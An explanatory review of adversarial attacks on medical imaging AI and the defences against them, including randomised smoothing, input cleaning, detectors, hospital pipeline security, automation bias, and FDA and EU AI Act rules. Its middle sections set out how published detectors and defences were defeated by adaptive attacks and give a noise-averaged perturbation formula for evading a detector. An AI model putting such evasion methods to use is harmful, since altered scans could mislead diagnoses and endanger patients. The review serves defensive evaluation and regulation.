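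Wiedeman and Wang measured uncertainty by calculating the entropy of the three networks' average answer, which is higher when the probability is spread more evenly over the possible diagnoses, and subtracting the average entropy of their separate answers. If two networks are certain of a normal rhythm and the third is certain of atrial fibrillation, the result is 0.64. If all three give the same probabilities of 60% and 40%, the result is 0 because they agree.

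The table gives results for single-lead traces under a strong smoothed attack with full access to all three networks. The last column is the share of wrong answers that the ensemble marked as uncertain, averaged over all possible cutoffs.

| Ensemble | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy under attack | Errors marked uncertain under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 83.8% | 3.3% | 17% |
| Dissimilar networks | 85.6% | 3.9% | 67% |
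| Adversarially trained | 83.4% | 59.2% | 23% |

The dissimilar networks were wrong about almost every attacked trace, just like the ordinary ones, but they disagreed with each other much more often. A hospital could send the traces they disagree on to a cardiologist. Adversarial training kept the diagnosis correct more often but gave less warning when it was wrong.

For 12-lead traces, however, adversarial training reduced accuracy on clean traces from 80.3% to 58.4%, and raised accuracy under the weakest PGD attack only from 33.0% to 40.4%. Wiedeman and Wang think that such complex data would need larger networks and more training. The dissimilar networks lost no accuracy on clean traces, but they marked more correct answers as uncertain than the ordinary ensemble did.

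Dissimilar networks also took less time to train. The regression penalty added about ten minutes to roughly six hours of training per network, whereas adversarial training added two hours. However, the attack in these experiments was designed only to make the networks' predictions wrong. An attacker who knew about the uncertainty check would also try to make their predictions agree.

### A guarantee from random noise

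These results hold only for the attacks that the researchers tried. Certified robustness goes further by proving that no change below a stated size can alter the prediction. The main method for large networks is randomised smoothing. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) proves a tight guarantee for this method, which applies to a network of any design.

The method adds random noise with standard deviation σ to every value in the image, then runs the network. It repeats this many times with new noise and reports the most common answer. Small adversarial changes have little effect on that answer because the noise is much larger.

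Suppose the network calls 90% of the noisy copies of a mole "malignant" and 10% "benign". An attacker who changes the image moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same amount. Let d be the total change, meaning the square root of the sum of the squared changes. In the worst case, a flat boundary separates the "malignant" copies from the "benign" ones and the attacker moves the cloud straight towards it. The share of "malignant" answers is then

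Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.9) − d/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. No other arrangement gives a lower share. It stays above one half as long as d is smaller than the certified radius,

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

where p is the share of the commonest answer. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, this is 0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32, for pixel values between 0 and 1.

Nobody can run the network on every possible noisy copy, so the software has to estimate p. *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (2021) describes the usual procedure. The software runs the network on one set of noisy copies to find the most common answer, then on a second, separate set to count how often that answer appears. From the count, it calculates a lower limit on p that holds with high confidence. If the limit is above one half, the software reports the answer and the radius. Otherwise it gives no answer.

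### How much the guarantee covers

If the attacker spreads a total change of 0.32 evenly over the 150,528 values of a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, each value changes by

0.32 / √150,528 ≈ 0.0008,

or about 0.2 of a brightness step. The guarantee is more useful against concentrated changes, since it also covers 100 values that each change by eight steps. But it doesn't cover the usual attack in which every value may change by one step. The total change is then 1.52, nearly five times the radius.

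More noisy copies would not solve this. With σ = 0.25, certifying a radius of 1.52 at 99.9% confidence would take about 12 billion copies, all with the same answer, because p would have to be so close to 1. Raising σ to 1 would lower the required p to about 0.94, but the typical noise would then be as large as the whole range from black to white. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) notes that this kind of noise certifies only limits on total change. Researchers have tried other kinds of noise to cover other limits, and some have proved negative results about smoothing.

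Even σ = 0.25 means noise with a standard deviation of 64 brightness steps. Its effect on a diagnosis depends on the size of the abnormality. If a spot is ten steps darker than its surroundings and covers 20 by 20 pixels, averaging over it reduces the noise to about three steps, and a network can still find it. If the same spot covers only 3 by 3 pixels, like a tiny bleed in a retinal photograph, about 21 steps of noise remain and the spot is lost. A brief search found no measurements of how much accuracy medical classifiers lose with certified smoothing, but the loss is likely to be greatest for small, early signs of disease.

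Removing the noise before classification may reduce the loss. Dong and colleagues describe MedRDF, which makes noisy copies of a medical image, cleans each one with a custom denoiser and takes a majority vote of the resulting classifications. It works with an existing model and gives the doctor a confidence score.

*Certification of Deep Learning Models for Medical Image Segmentation* (2023) extends randomised smoothing to models that outline organs or lesions. These models give an answer for each pixel, so each pixel needs its own guarantee. If each guarantee had a 0.1% chance of being wrong, about 50 of the 50,176 in an image might be wrong. Each guarantee must therefore meet a stricter confidence level, which requires more noisy copies of the image or leaves more pixels without an answer.

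A certificate also does not show that the answer is right. A model that labelled every mole "benign" would have the largest certified radius the procedure can give on every image, but it would miss every melanoma.

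## Checking and cleaning inputs, and testing whether a defence holds

A hospital that buys a finished model usually can't retrain it, which rules out adversarial training. The hospital can still clean each image before running the model, average the model's outputs over several altered copies of the image, or send suspicious images to a person.

Dong and colleagues describe cleaning as the choice of a function ψ that transforms every incoming image:

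minimise over ψ the average of [ L(θ, ψ(x + δ), y) + λ · L(θ, ψ(x), y) ].

The model's parameters θ stay fixed. The first term is the loss on an attacked image after cleaning, and the second, weighted by λ, is the loss on an ordinary image after cleaning. The function ψ can be a simple filter or a neural network.

### What cleaning removes

A Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it. With a standard deviation of one pixel, it shrinks a pattern of alternating light and dark columns to about 1% of its strength, so it works well against very fine perturbations. But it also cuts the contrast of a one-pixel spot to 16% of its original value. A median filter replaces each pixel with the middle value of the nine in the 3-by-3 square around it. A straight line one pixel wide fills only three of the nine, so the filter erases it, and that line could be a hairline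 fracture. Dong and colleagues warn that the regions that decide a diagnosis often occupy only a few pixels, which makes cleaning riskier for medical images than for photographs.

Compression discards detail by rounding. Suppose software rounds 256 brightness levels to 32, spaced eight levels apart, and an attacker has raised a large group of pixels by two levels. About three-quarters of those pixels round to the same value as before, but the rest jump by eight levels. The average change is still two levels, so the attack would work about as well on a weighted-sum model as it would without rounding. Rounding may also erase a lesion that differs from its surroundings by less than eight levels.

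Averaging runs the model on several randomly resized, shifted or blurred copies of the image and averages the outputs. A perturbation that depends on exact pixel positions may fail on some of the copies. Each copy requires another run of the model, and if a small lesion is detected in only two copies out of five, its average score may fall below the cutoff. The method resembles randomised smoothing but does not guarantee robustness.

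A generative model can also rebuild the image, which researchers call purification. One version searches for the image closest to the incoming one among those that a generator can produce:

minimise ‖x − G(z)‖² over z,

where z is a short list of numbers that the generator G turns into an image. Another version adds enough random noise to drown the perturbation, and a network then removes the noise step by step. Whatever the generator can't reproduce is lost, and that may include a rare tumour. Mirsky and colleagues erased lung nodules on purpose by having a generator fill the gap with typical tissue. A purifier that learned mostly from healthy scans could do the same by accident.

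A detector computes a score for how unusual an image is, often from features inside the diagnostic network, and flags the image if the score is too high. It does not change the image, so no diagnostic detail is lost, but someone has to deal with the false alarms.

### Two attacks on thyroid ultrasound

Dietrich and McShannon (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning-Based Thyroid Nodule Segmentation in Ultrasound*, tested filtering and averaging on a network that outlines nodules (lumps) in the thyroid gland. They trained a U-Net, a common type of convolutional network, on 140 of the 192 nodules in a public collection of ultrasound clips from 167 patients, and tested it on 31 others from patients not included in the training set.

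The attacker can see only the outline that the model returns and may submit 500 altered images per clip. Both attacks generate random candidates and look for the most damaging one.

The speckle attack imitates the grain that ultrasound images naturally have. The software gives each pixel a weight w that depends on its distance from the edge of the predicted nodule, so that the changes concentrate around the edge. It then draws noise n from a distribution that approximates real speckle, smooths it, and changes each pixel in proportion to its brightness:

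x′ = x · (1 + a · w · n),

where the strength a lies between 0.03 and 0.20. The frequency attack, like Hanif's attack on three-dimensional scans, alters the image's frequency spectrum. It shifts the waves of medium fineness, which carry much of the tissue's texture, by random amounts.

Dietrich and McShannon tried three defences. Denoising applied a slight blur and then a 3-by-3 median filter. Random preprocessing averaged the model's output over five resized and blurred copies. The ensemble also used five copies, but shifted them, changed their brightness and added noise as well. It gave more weight to pixels on which the copies agreed.

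The table gives the Dice coefficient, then the distance in pixels between the predicted and true outlines, on images 256 pixels wide. The distance is the largest gap after ignoring the worst 5%.

| Defence | No attack | Speckle attack | Frequency attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.76; 32.9 | 0.47; 47.6 | 0.65; 40.9 |
| Denoising | 0.76; 40.8 | 0.57; 49.6 | 0.67; 48.5 |
| Random preprocessing | 0.76; 37.1 | 0.55; 48.3 | 0.67; 43.7 |
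| Ensemble | 0.76; 37.3 | 0.55; 49.1 | 0.66; 43.3 |

All three defences significantly improved the Dice coefficient under the speckle attack. Denoising recovered 36% of the loss, random preprocessing 29% and the ensemble 28%. None significantly changed it under the frequency attack, but the study used only 31 images and could have missed a useful benefit. For random preprocessing, the 95% confidence interval for the change in the Dice coefficient ran from −0.03 to +0.07, and a gain of 0.07 would recover more than half of the 0.11 lost to the attack.

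Dietrich and McShannon describe the loss of performance on unaltered images as negligible, because the Dice coefficient hardly changed. But the distance between the outlines grew by 13% to 24%. After denoising, the model marked 81% of each nodule's area instead of 76%, but it also marked more healthy tissue, so its outlines became too large. That matters to a doctor checking whether a nodule is growing. No defence reduced the distance under either attack.

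The attacks were also less realistic than they appear. The software scored each candidate against a radiologist's outline, which an attacker would have to draw or approximate. Dietrich and McShannon call the speckle changes visually subtle based on a similarity score of 0.94 out of 1, but they did not ask radiologists to judge them. A typical pixel changed by about six brightness steps out of 255, but the largest change was about 69.

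They created the altered images once, using the undefended model, and then applied each defence to them. They consider this realistic because an attacker may not know that the hospital has added a defence. But an attacker who works by trial and error doesn't need to know, because they can submit their 500 images to the defended system and keep whichever ones get past the defence.

### Attacks designed for the defence

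An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it has to defeat. The formula for cleaning does not account for such attacks because, unlike the formula for adversarial training, it treats δ as given, so the attacker never responds to the choice of ψ.

In *The Security of Deep Learning Defences for Medical Imaging*, Levy, Amit and colleagues (2022) let the attacker respond to five defences that other teams had published at well-known conferences, while keeping the perturbations within the limits those teams had used.

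One defence was a detector that learns how the features in the network's last hidden layer vary across ordinary scans and flags improbable combinations. To evade it, the attacker adds a second term to the loss, so that the perturbation has to produce both a wrong diagnosis and ordinary-looking features. The detector's own formula made this search unstable. Levy and colleagues replaced it with

‖h − μ‖²,

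where h is the list of features for the altered scan and μ is the average list for ordinary scans. Images that satisfied this simpler formula also got past the real detector.

Another team had combined several networks, expecting an attacker to struggle to fool them all at once. To attack this combination, Levy and colleagues averaged one-step perturbations computed separately for each network. For a network with a built-in denoiser, they assumed no access to the model, so they trained substitutes with the same kind of denoiser and transferred the attack from those.

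The two remaining defences resisted attack slightly better. One combined adversarial training with a detector that used a separate profile for each diagnosis. The attack first looked for the easiest wrong diagnosis, then made both the network and the detector assign it high confidence. The other defence added radial basis function layers, which make gradients harder to use. The team got past it by taking many small steps and choosing from several attack algorithms.

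The table shows accuracy, which for the detectors also reflects whether they caught the attack.

| Defence and images | No attack | Original team's attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature detector, chest X-ray | 95.2% | 90.4% | 4% |
| Several networks, lung CT | 84.7% | 80.4% | 0% |
| Built-in denoiser, chest X-ray | 85.5% | 43.2% | 3% |
| Adversarial training and detector, chest X-ray | 79.5% | 45.4% | 19.4% |
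| Adversarial training and detector, retinal scan | 99% | 52.1% | 14.1% |
| Added layers, chest X-ray | 84.6% | 50% | 22.9% |

Levy and colleagues rebuilt all five defences, using a different network for two because the published design worked poorly on their data. Their exact figures may therefore not apply to the original defences. But they got results similar to the published ones when they used the original attacks, and the adaptive attacks did far more damage than the original ones.

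These defences mostly made damaging perturbations harder to find but did not make them rare. This weakness was already well known. Levy and colleagues cite a 2017 paper in which Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten detection methods. Ma and colleagues found that software can easily detect attacks on medical images, but their finding has the same limitation. They suggest that the attacks may be easy to detect because they alter regions away from the disease. An attacker could avoid this by altering only the diseased region.

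### A claim that nobody can craft an adaptive attack

Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska (2026) propose a detector for adversarial attacks that needs no training. Their paper, *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks*, appeared in the June 2026 proceedings of CVPR, a leading computer vision conference.

The software records the model's probability of disease, adds random noise to the scan and records the probability again. It repeats this eight times and takes the median. It flags the scan if the probability has changed by more than a threshold. The standard threshold is twice the standard deviation of the changes that noise causes in ordinary scans. The best general noise level was 0.03, or about eight brightness steps.

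They tested the method on three networks and three collections (children's chest X-rays, brain MRI and retinal photographs), using four standard attacks. On average, it detected 94.8% of the attacked images and wrongly flagged 3.0% of the ordinary ones. The 99.8% in their summary is the best result from the 36 combinations of network, collection and attack, and the worst was 81.7%. These figures cover only successful attacks on images that the model had originally classified correctly. On all 624 chest X-rays in one test, including failed attacks and images the model had misread from the start, detection fell to 86.1%. Missing a failed attack does little harm, so the lower figure is less of a concern than it may seem.

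A bigger problem is that each attack stopped as soon as the model's answer flipped. This left the image only just on the wrong side of the boundary, where a small disturbance can easily push it back. Adding noise doesn't remove a perturbation, although Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska explain their results by arguing that the noise is stronger and swamps it. In the weighted-sum model with 150,528 values, noise of this strength typically moves the score by 0.12, whereas a calculated change of two brightness steps moves it by 11.8, so the answer would stay wrong and the detector would measure almost no change.

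An attacker who knew about the detector would therefore continue after the answer flipped and look for a perturbation that also works on noisy copies:

minimise the average of L(θ, x + δ + η, t) over many random samples of noise η, with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i.

Here t is the wrong answer the attacker wants. If the model gives t with high confidence both with and without noise, the probability of t hardly changes and the detector does not flag the input. With 20 noise samples, each step takes 20 gradient calculations instead of one, which is feasible.

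Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska nevertheless list "the inability to craft an adaptive attack" among the method's strengths. They argue that an attack that survives noise is difficult to create because noise destroys information, but they did not report trying to create one. Other researchers have made perturbations that survive similar treatment. Most of Han and colleagues' altered heart traces still worked after noise was added, and Wang and colleagues' recalculated pathology pattern still worked after blurring. Those experiments used other data and networks, so they don't prove that this detector would fail, but failure seems more likely than not.

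Only a mathematical proof could rule out every adaptive attack. For a given scan, it would have to show that no perturbation within the budget can change the diagnosis while keeping the difference before and after noise below the threshold. Randomised smoothing provides related proofs, but only for small total changes. Without a proof, the best evidence is that the attack above keeps failing when run with many steps, many starting points and several budgets. The team would also have to show that the same attack succeeds once the budget is large enough, since otherwise the attack itself may be faulty. Publishing the code would let outsiders try to break the defence.

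### A thousand false alarms for each attack

Even a detector that resists adaptive attacks may be of little use if attacks are rare. Suppose attackers alter one scan in 100,000, and a detector catches 99% of altered scans and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary ones. Among 10 million scans, 100 would be altered, and the detector would catch 99 of them. It would also flag 99,999 of the 9,999,900 ordinary scans, or about 1,000 false alarms for each altered scan it catches.

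At the average rates that Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska report, staff would get nearly 3,200 false alarms for each true one. A hospital that takes 200,000 scans a year would get about 16 alarms a day and face about two attacks a year. Staff would probably stop taking the alarms seriously long before the first attack.

Catching more attacks barely reduces the number of false alarms per detected attack. If the detector in the first example caught every attack, that number would fall only from 1,010 to 1,000. To get one false alarm per detected attack, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.001%. Demonstrating such a low rate with 95% confidence would take about 300,000 ordinary scans without a false alarm.

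A second detector could reduce the number of alarms if both had to flag a scan. If each had a 1% false-alarm rate and their mistakes were independent, the ratio of false alarms to real ones would fall to about ten to one. In practice, a grainy scan might well trigger both detectors, so the ratio could fall less.

Detectors make more sense where attacks are more likely. If one in 100 of the images that clinics send to an insurer were altered, the same detector would raise one false alarm for each true one, and an auditor could investigate both. A hospital can also tolerate many more alarms if the only consequence is that a radiologist reads the scan without the software's help. Nobody knows the real rate of attacks, so a hospital can calculate its workload from false alarms but not how many attacks it would catch.

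### What tests on chest X-rays get wrong

In a 2023 workshop paper, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Chest X-ray Classification*, Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues reviewed 16 studies of attacks on chest X-ray models. All 16 used a single collection of X-rays. Nine reduced the diagnosis to two classes, nine tested only one network design, and only five considered an attacker without full access. Fourteen used potentially strong attacks, but with very few steps and a limited budget. Only two tested a strong defence.

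Ghamizi and colleagues also identify problems that arise from the medical task. An everyday photograph in a standard test has one correct label, but a chest X-ray can show several diseases at once. If an attack moves the model's top score from one of the patient's diseases to another, the usual measure counts the attack as a success even though the answer is still correct.

Radiologists also disagree about what an X-ray shows, and one large X-ray collection, CheXpert, has a separate label for "uncertain". When the true answer is in doubt, a model's apparent error under attack may be a reading that some radiologists would accept.

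Finally, some errors do more harm than others. Confusing two diseases that have the same treatment may make no difference to the patient, whereas missing a collapsed lung can be fatal.

To allow for several diseases and for disagreement, the team compares the model's k highest-ranked diseases with the k most probable true ones and calculates the share that match. If the true top three are pneumonia, fluid around the lung and an enlarged heart, and the attacked model ranks pneumonia, an enlarged heart and a nodule highest, the share for k = 3 is two-thirds. However, many X-rays have only one or two recorded diseases, and the definition leaves unclear what should fill the remaining places.

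The choice of k changed which model scored best. Under a PGD attack at 1/255 with full access to the model, a model trained on the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) dataset scored 13.8% for k = 1, while one trained on PadChest, a Spanish dataset, scored 8.3%. For k = 3, the PadChest model scored 34.9% and the NIH model 21.4%.

Ghamizi and colleagues conclude that earlier reports of 100% attack success are far from true, but their own figures raise doubts about their attack. Increasing the perturbation budget raised robust accuracy for k = 1 from 3.8% to 8.1%. This increase can't reflect the model's true robustness, because an attacker with a larger budget can still use the smaller perturbation. They suspect that 25 attack steps were too few. Full access to a model should also help the attacker, yet for four of the six models, perturbations computed on at least one other model lowered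 this accuracy more than those computed on the model itself. The paper does not give scores on unaltered images by the same measure, so it is hard to tell how much of the error the attack caused.

Their measure of harm, called RISK, multiplies the model's score for each disease by how rarely that disease occurs together with the originally predicted one, and adds the results. An attack that makes the model report an implausible disease therefore counts as more dangerous. But if an attack lowered every score to zero, so that a sick patient appeared healthy, RISK would also be zero. It would be better to base the measure on doctors' ratings of how much each error would harm a patient.

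### What a credible test should report

Ghamizi and colleagues recommend a precise and realistic threat model, a measure suited to the task, and strong attacks aimed at the most harmful errors. Together with the problems in the other studies, this suggests a short list of what a test should report:

- who the attacker is, what they know and can change, and whether clinicians noticed the changes when asked to look for them;
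- results on unaltered images by every measure used under attack, including how well the model still finds small lesions after cleaning;
- an attack designed for the complete system, defence included, with its number of steps and starting points;
- checks that the attack works, such as robust accuracy that never rises with the budget and a control with random noise of the same size;
- results for several collections and network designs, with each patient's images kept in one group;
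- which errors the attack caused, how much harm each would do, and how often specialists disagree about the same images;
- for a detector, the false-alarm rate on a hospital's ordinary scans, including poor ones, and the number of false alarms per attack at a stated attack rate.

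## Protecting the clinical pipeline, and what regulators ask for

A vulnerable model does less harm if few people can alter its inputs. Hospitals can therefore protect the route an image takes from the scanner to the archive, then to the model and into the radiologist's report. *Medicine in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that attackers may alter a medical AI system's inputs, stored information or outputs, so protecting one stage is not enough.

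### From the scanner to the archive

Scanners save images as DICOM files, the standard format for medical images. Each file holds the pixels and a header with details such as the patient's name and the scanner's settings. Hospitals do not always encrypt these files on their internal networks. Mirsky and colleagues intercepted a hospital's CT scans, with its permission, by plugging a small computer into the network near the scanner.

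Encrypting the connection between the scanner and the archive stops someone on the network from reading the files or changing them unnoticed, provided that the two systems also check each other's identity. It does not protect a file after it arrives. An intruder who has broken into the archive can alter the stored copy, and the archive will then send the altered copy to the model over an encrypted connection.

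A digital signature lasts longer because it stays with the file. The scanner computes a hash of the pixels and selected header fields, then signs the hash with a secret key. Software that later receives the file recomputes the hash and checks it against the signature with the matching public key. Changing one pixel by one brightness step produces a completely different hash, so this check detects an invisible perturbation as reliably as a tumour drawn into the image.

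Signatures are optional in DICOM, so if an archive accepts unsigned files, an attacker can alter an image and delete its signature. A signature that covers the patient's name no longer matches after a clerk corrects a misspelling, but leaving the name out of the signature lets an attacker swap two patients' scans. The archive could sign the corrected file again, but an attacker who stole the archive's key could then sign altered files.

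A signature also does not show what happened before signing. Malware on the scanner could alter the image before the scanner signs it. In the insurance fraud that Finlayson and colleagues describe, the clinic owns the camera and might control the signing key. Even if the key were locked inside the camera, the clinic could still choose its most alarming genuine photograph.

### Access to the archive and the model

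Access control limits who can open, change or add files. It keeps out strangers and should stop someone with a receptionist's stolen password from opening the training data, but it does little against people whose jobs require access. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* lists radiology technicians, pathology staff and research coordinators among the insiders who could add poisoned samples during ordinary work, without touching the model's code. A hospital could require a second person to approve changes to stored images, but that wouldn't stop a technician from adding a false new image.

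Query limits restrict how often someone can run the model. At 200 queries a day, estimating a single gradient pixel by pixel for the X-ray of 50,176 pixels would take about 250 days. The thyroid attack that Dietrich and McShannon tested needed 500 queries per clip, which would take less than three days. A busy department may need a daily limit far above 200. Limiting the number of nearly identical images makes more sense, since a patient rarely has dozens of almost the same X-ray. Query limits also help against inputs designed to slow a model down or waste energy, which Chang and colleagues count as attacks on availability. They do not prevent a transfer attack, which may need only one submission.

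The hospital can also withhold information that users don't need. Chang and colleagues warn that attackers can use a model's explanations to strengthen other attacks. Radiologists may want those explanations, though, so hiding them from everyone has a clinical drawback.

Logs record who opened or changed a file and when. They are more useful if the software also saves the hash of every image the model processes, along with the model's version and its score. An investigator can then check whether the image now in the archive is the one the model processed. The logs should be kept on a separate system that an intruder in the archive cannot edit. Logs seldom stop an attack as it happens, and an insider's entries may look like routine work.

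### Monitoring outputs and falling back

Monitoring can reveal an attack that other defences missed, if it affects enough patients. Suppose a model reads 1,000 chest X-rays a week and normally flags 10% of them. The weekly count of flagged X-rays will be about 100, with a standard deviation of 9.5, so nearly every week will fall between 72 and 128. The count would expose a saboteur who caused 50 extra false alarms in a week, but not a fraudster who caused five or a backdoor that nobody had triggered yet. A new scanner or a flu epidemic could also raise the count, so an unusual week is a reason to investigate but does not prove an attack.

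Abtahi and colleagues propose a disagreement check that has not yet been tested. It could compare a model's current version with the previous two. This could expose poisoning introduced at the latest retraining, but not poisoning that all three versions share.

Once staff suspect an attack, they need a way to work without the model. Chang and colleagues argue that systems monitoring patients in critical condition must recover quickly from malicious behaviour as well as detect it. In radiology, the simplest fallback is for radiologists to read the scans unaided. This works only if the department still has enough radiologists and they can reach the original images while the archive is under investigation. If a model has replaced the second reader of every mammogram, for example, the department will find it hard to switch the model off at short notice.

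| Safeguard | What it stops | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted transfer | Reading or altering images on the network | Changes at the scanner, in the archive or in the model's software |
| Digital signature | Undetected changes after signing, however small | Changes before signing, a stolen key, or unsigned files if the archive accepts them |
| Access control | Outsiders, and staff who have no need for the data | An authorised insider or a stolen account with the right permissions |
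| Query limits | Attacks that need many attempts | Transfer attacks and universal perturbations |
| Logging | Little at the time, but it helps investigators later | Changes that look like normal work |
| Output monitoring | Attacks that change many results | Attacks on a few patients |
| Unaided reading | Further harm from a compromised model | Forged anatomy, and attacks nobody has noticed |

None of these safeguards corrects a poisoned model that arrives from its supplier with a valid signature.

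### What a radiologist catches

In their review *Adversarial artificial intelligence in radiology*, Dietrich, Gong and Patlas (2025) warn that radiologists may be unable to see adversarial attacks. A radiologist who reads the image independently can still overrule a model fooled by an invisible perturbation, but forged anatomy would mislead both the radiologist and the model. A tumour outline that is one pixel too small may also go unnoticed, since few radiologists would redraw it to check.

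The bigger weakness is that radiologists who have seen the model's answer may not read the images independently. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to grade mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, but the researchers had made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was correct | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
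|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

A successful attack would show radiologists the same kind of wrong suggestion they saw in this study, although no model was attacked in it. More experienced radiologists did better, but when the suggestion was wrong, even the most experienced group was wrong more often than right. Results from an experiment with prepared errors may overstate or understate what happens in a clinic, where radiologists know their software and their decisions affect patients.

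A hospital can ask radiologists to record their own opinion before they see the model's. This keeps their check independent but loses some of the time the software was meant to save. The safeguard also fails if the software selects which scans radiologists read. A radiologist will then review a false alarm but may never see a scan that the model wrongly clears, so an attack that hides disease is more dangerous than one that causes a false alarm.

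### The American rules

The FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) is the main American document on the security of medical devices. The agency issued this guidance on 3 February 2026 to replace a version from June 2025. It covers devices that contain AI and describes what manufacturers should submit before they sell a device. The guidance is not binding, but since March 2023, section 524B of the federal device law has required makers of "cyber devices" to plan for handling vulnerabilities, maintain processes that give reasonable assurance of security, and supply a list of the device's software components. Cyber devices contain software, can connect to the internet and have features that could be vulnerable to attack.

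The FDA asks manufacturers for a threat model of the whole system, including the supply chain and the hospital's network. It recommends assuming that an adversary controls that network and can alter, drop and replay data. A manufacturer that followed this advice would have to account for interception between the scanner and the model. The FDA also asks how the manufacturer would deal with an attack that harms many patients at once, as a backdoor in a widely used model could.

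The FDA states that nobody can estimate the probability of a security incident from historical data, and that manufacturers should instead assess how easily someone could exploit a weakness. So a manufacturer can't dismiss evasion attacks merely because no hospital has reported one.

The recommended tests come from ordinary software security and include penetration testing, where specialists try to break in, and fuzz testing, which feeds the software malformed or unexpected inputs. Fuzz testing may find a file that crashes the software, but an adversarial X-ray is a valid file, and random changes almost never produce one. A manufacturer could therefore pass these tests without ever trying a gradient-based attack on its model. Similarly, the list of software components need not name the training images or pre-trained parameters used to build the model.

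A second document, the FDA's January 2025 draft *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, deals with AI more directly. It covers the whole life of an AI device and lists data poisoning and model evasion among the threats for manufacturers to consider. It was still a draft in spring 2026, when MedTech Dive reported that the head of the agency's device centre planned to issue a final version. The FDA had put the final version on its lower-priority B-list of planned guidance.

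Both documents concern medical devices. American law doesn't count software that only processes claims or billing as a medical device, so the device rules don't cover the insurers' models that people may have the strongest motive to fool.

### The European rules and their dates

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, goes further than the American guidance. It requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to change their outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the maker must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. The phrase "unauthorised third parties" covers a criminal who breaks into an archive more clearly than a doctor who is authorised to submit images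 and alters one.

Makers of medical devices do not have to comply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk duties to two different dates:

- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act;
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, listed in Annex I.

Medical devices and laboratory diagnostics are in Annex I, so any high-risk duties for them start on 2 August 2028. The law firm Cobalt reads the dates the same way. The Omnibus moved machinery out of the part of Annex I where the high-risk duties apply directly, but left medical devices there. The Act classes a medical device as high-risk if an outside body must assess it before sale, as is usual for diagnostic software.

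The earlier date applies to some other health care software. Annex III includes systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for health care, systems that assess risk and set prices for health insurance, and systems for emergency triage.

Under the Omnibus, a high-risk system already on the market before the rules apply to it has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. For systems intended for public authorities, makers and users must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless of design changes. A private clinic could therefore keep using a model from 2027 indefinitely if its design did not change significantly. Europe's medical device law already requires manufacturers of these models to manage information security, but unlike Article 15, it does not list adversarial examples or poisoning.

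The duties may change again before they apply. The Omnibus allows the European Commission to limit particular requirements where a product's own safety law gives equivalent protection. In December 2025, the Commission also proposed making the medical device rules the primary framework for AI devices, according to Taylor Wessing (2026), another law firm. Article 15 could then matter less for these devices than its text suggests.

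The Act also requires makers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on the output. Organisations that use these systems must keep their automatic logs for at least six months. If poisoning attacks go unnoticed for 6 to 12 months, as Abtahi and colleagues estimate, a hospital that kept logs for only the minimum period could delete the evidence before anyone looked for it.

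### Does any rule set a level of resistance?

None of these documents sets a minimum, such as 80% robust accuracy at a perturbation budget of 2/255. The FDA wants a documented assessment and evidence that the manufacturer's controls work. The AI Act requires resilience itself, but only to an "appropriate" level. Under the Act, the instructions for use must also state the level of robustness and cybersecurity that the manufacturer tested and that users can expect, though the manufacturer largely chooses that level.

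The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues is a voluntary reference that gives manufacturers and regulators shared names for attacks and describes the limits of known defences. Its 2025 edition replaced one from January 2024. A manufacturer could use the taxonomy as a checklist for the threat model that the FDA requests, so that the threat model covers at least evasion and poisoning.

A fixed robustness threshold would be easy to enforce, but developers could meet it with weak tests unless the rule specified the attack. Hasan and colleagues' malaria classifier, for example, looked fairly robust under a one-step attack. A threshold for small changes to pixels also would not measure resistance to forged tumours. Requiring an adaptive attack by independent testers, with its budget and results published, would probably be more useful. The FDA already asks penetration testers to report their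 independence, methods and findings, so extending this to attacks on the model itself would be a modest step.

### Reporting guidelines

Journals use reporting guidelines to tell researchers what a paper should contain. Chang and colleagues found that neither TRIPOD, for studies of prediction models, nor CONSORT-AI, for clinical trials of AI, required any analysis of a model's security. They suggested adding a security analysis to guidelines such as CONSORT-AI.

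TRIPOD+AI, which replaced the original TRIPOD in 2024, added no item on deliberate attacks. Its 27 items cover fairness and the sharing of data and code, and the closest one to the subject is about how users should handle missing or poor-quality inputs. CONSORT-AI, from 2020, calls for trial teams to describe the system's errors and how they identified them, which could include errors under attack but doesn't have to. It is unclear whether any later revision has changed this.

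A security item would fit better in TRIPOD+AI than in a trial guideline, because researchers can attack a model on stored images before any patient depends on it. For this item, researchers could state whether they tested an attack and, if so, which one and at what budget. At present, when a paper doesn't mention attacks, readers cannot tell whether the model resisted them or nobody tried.
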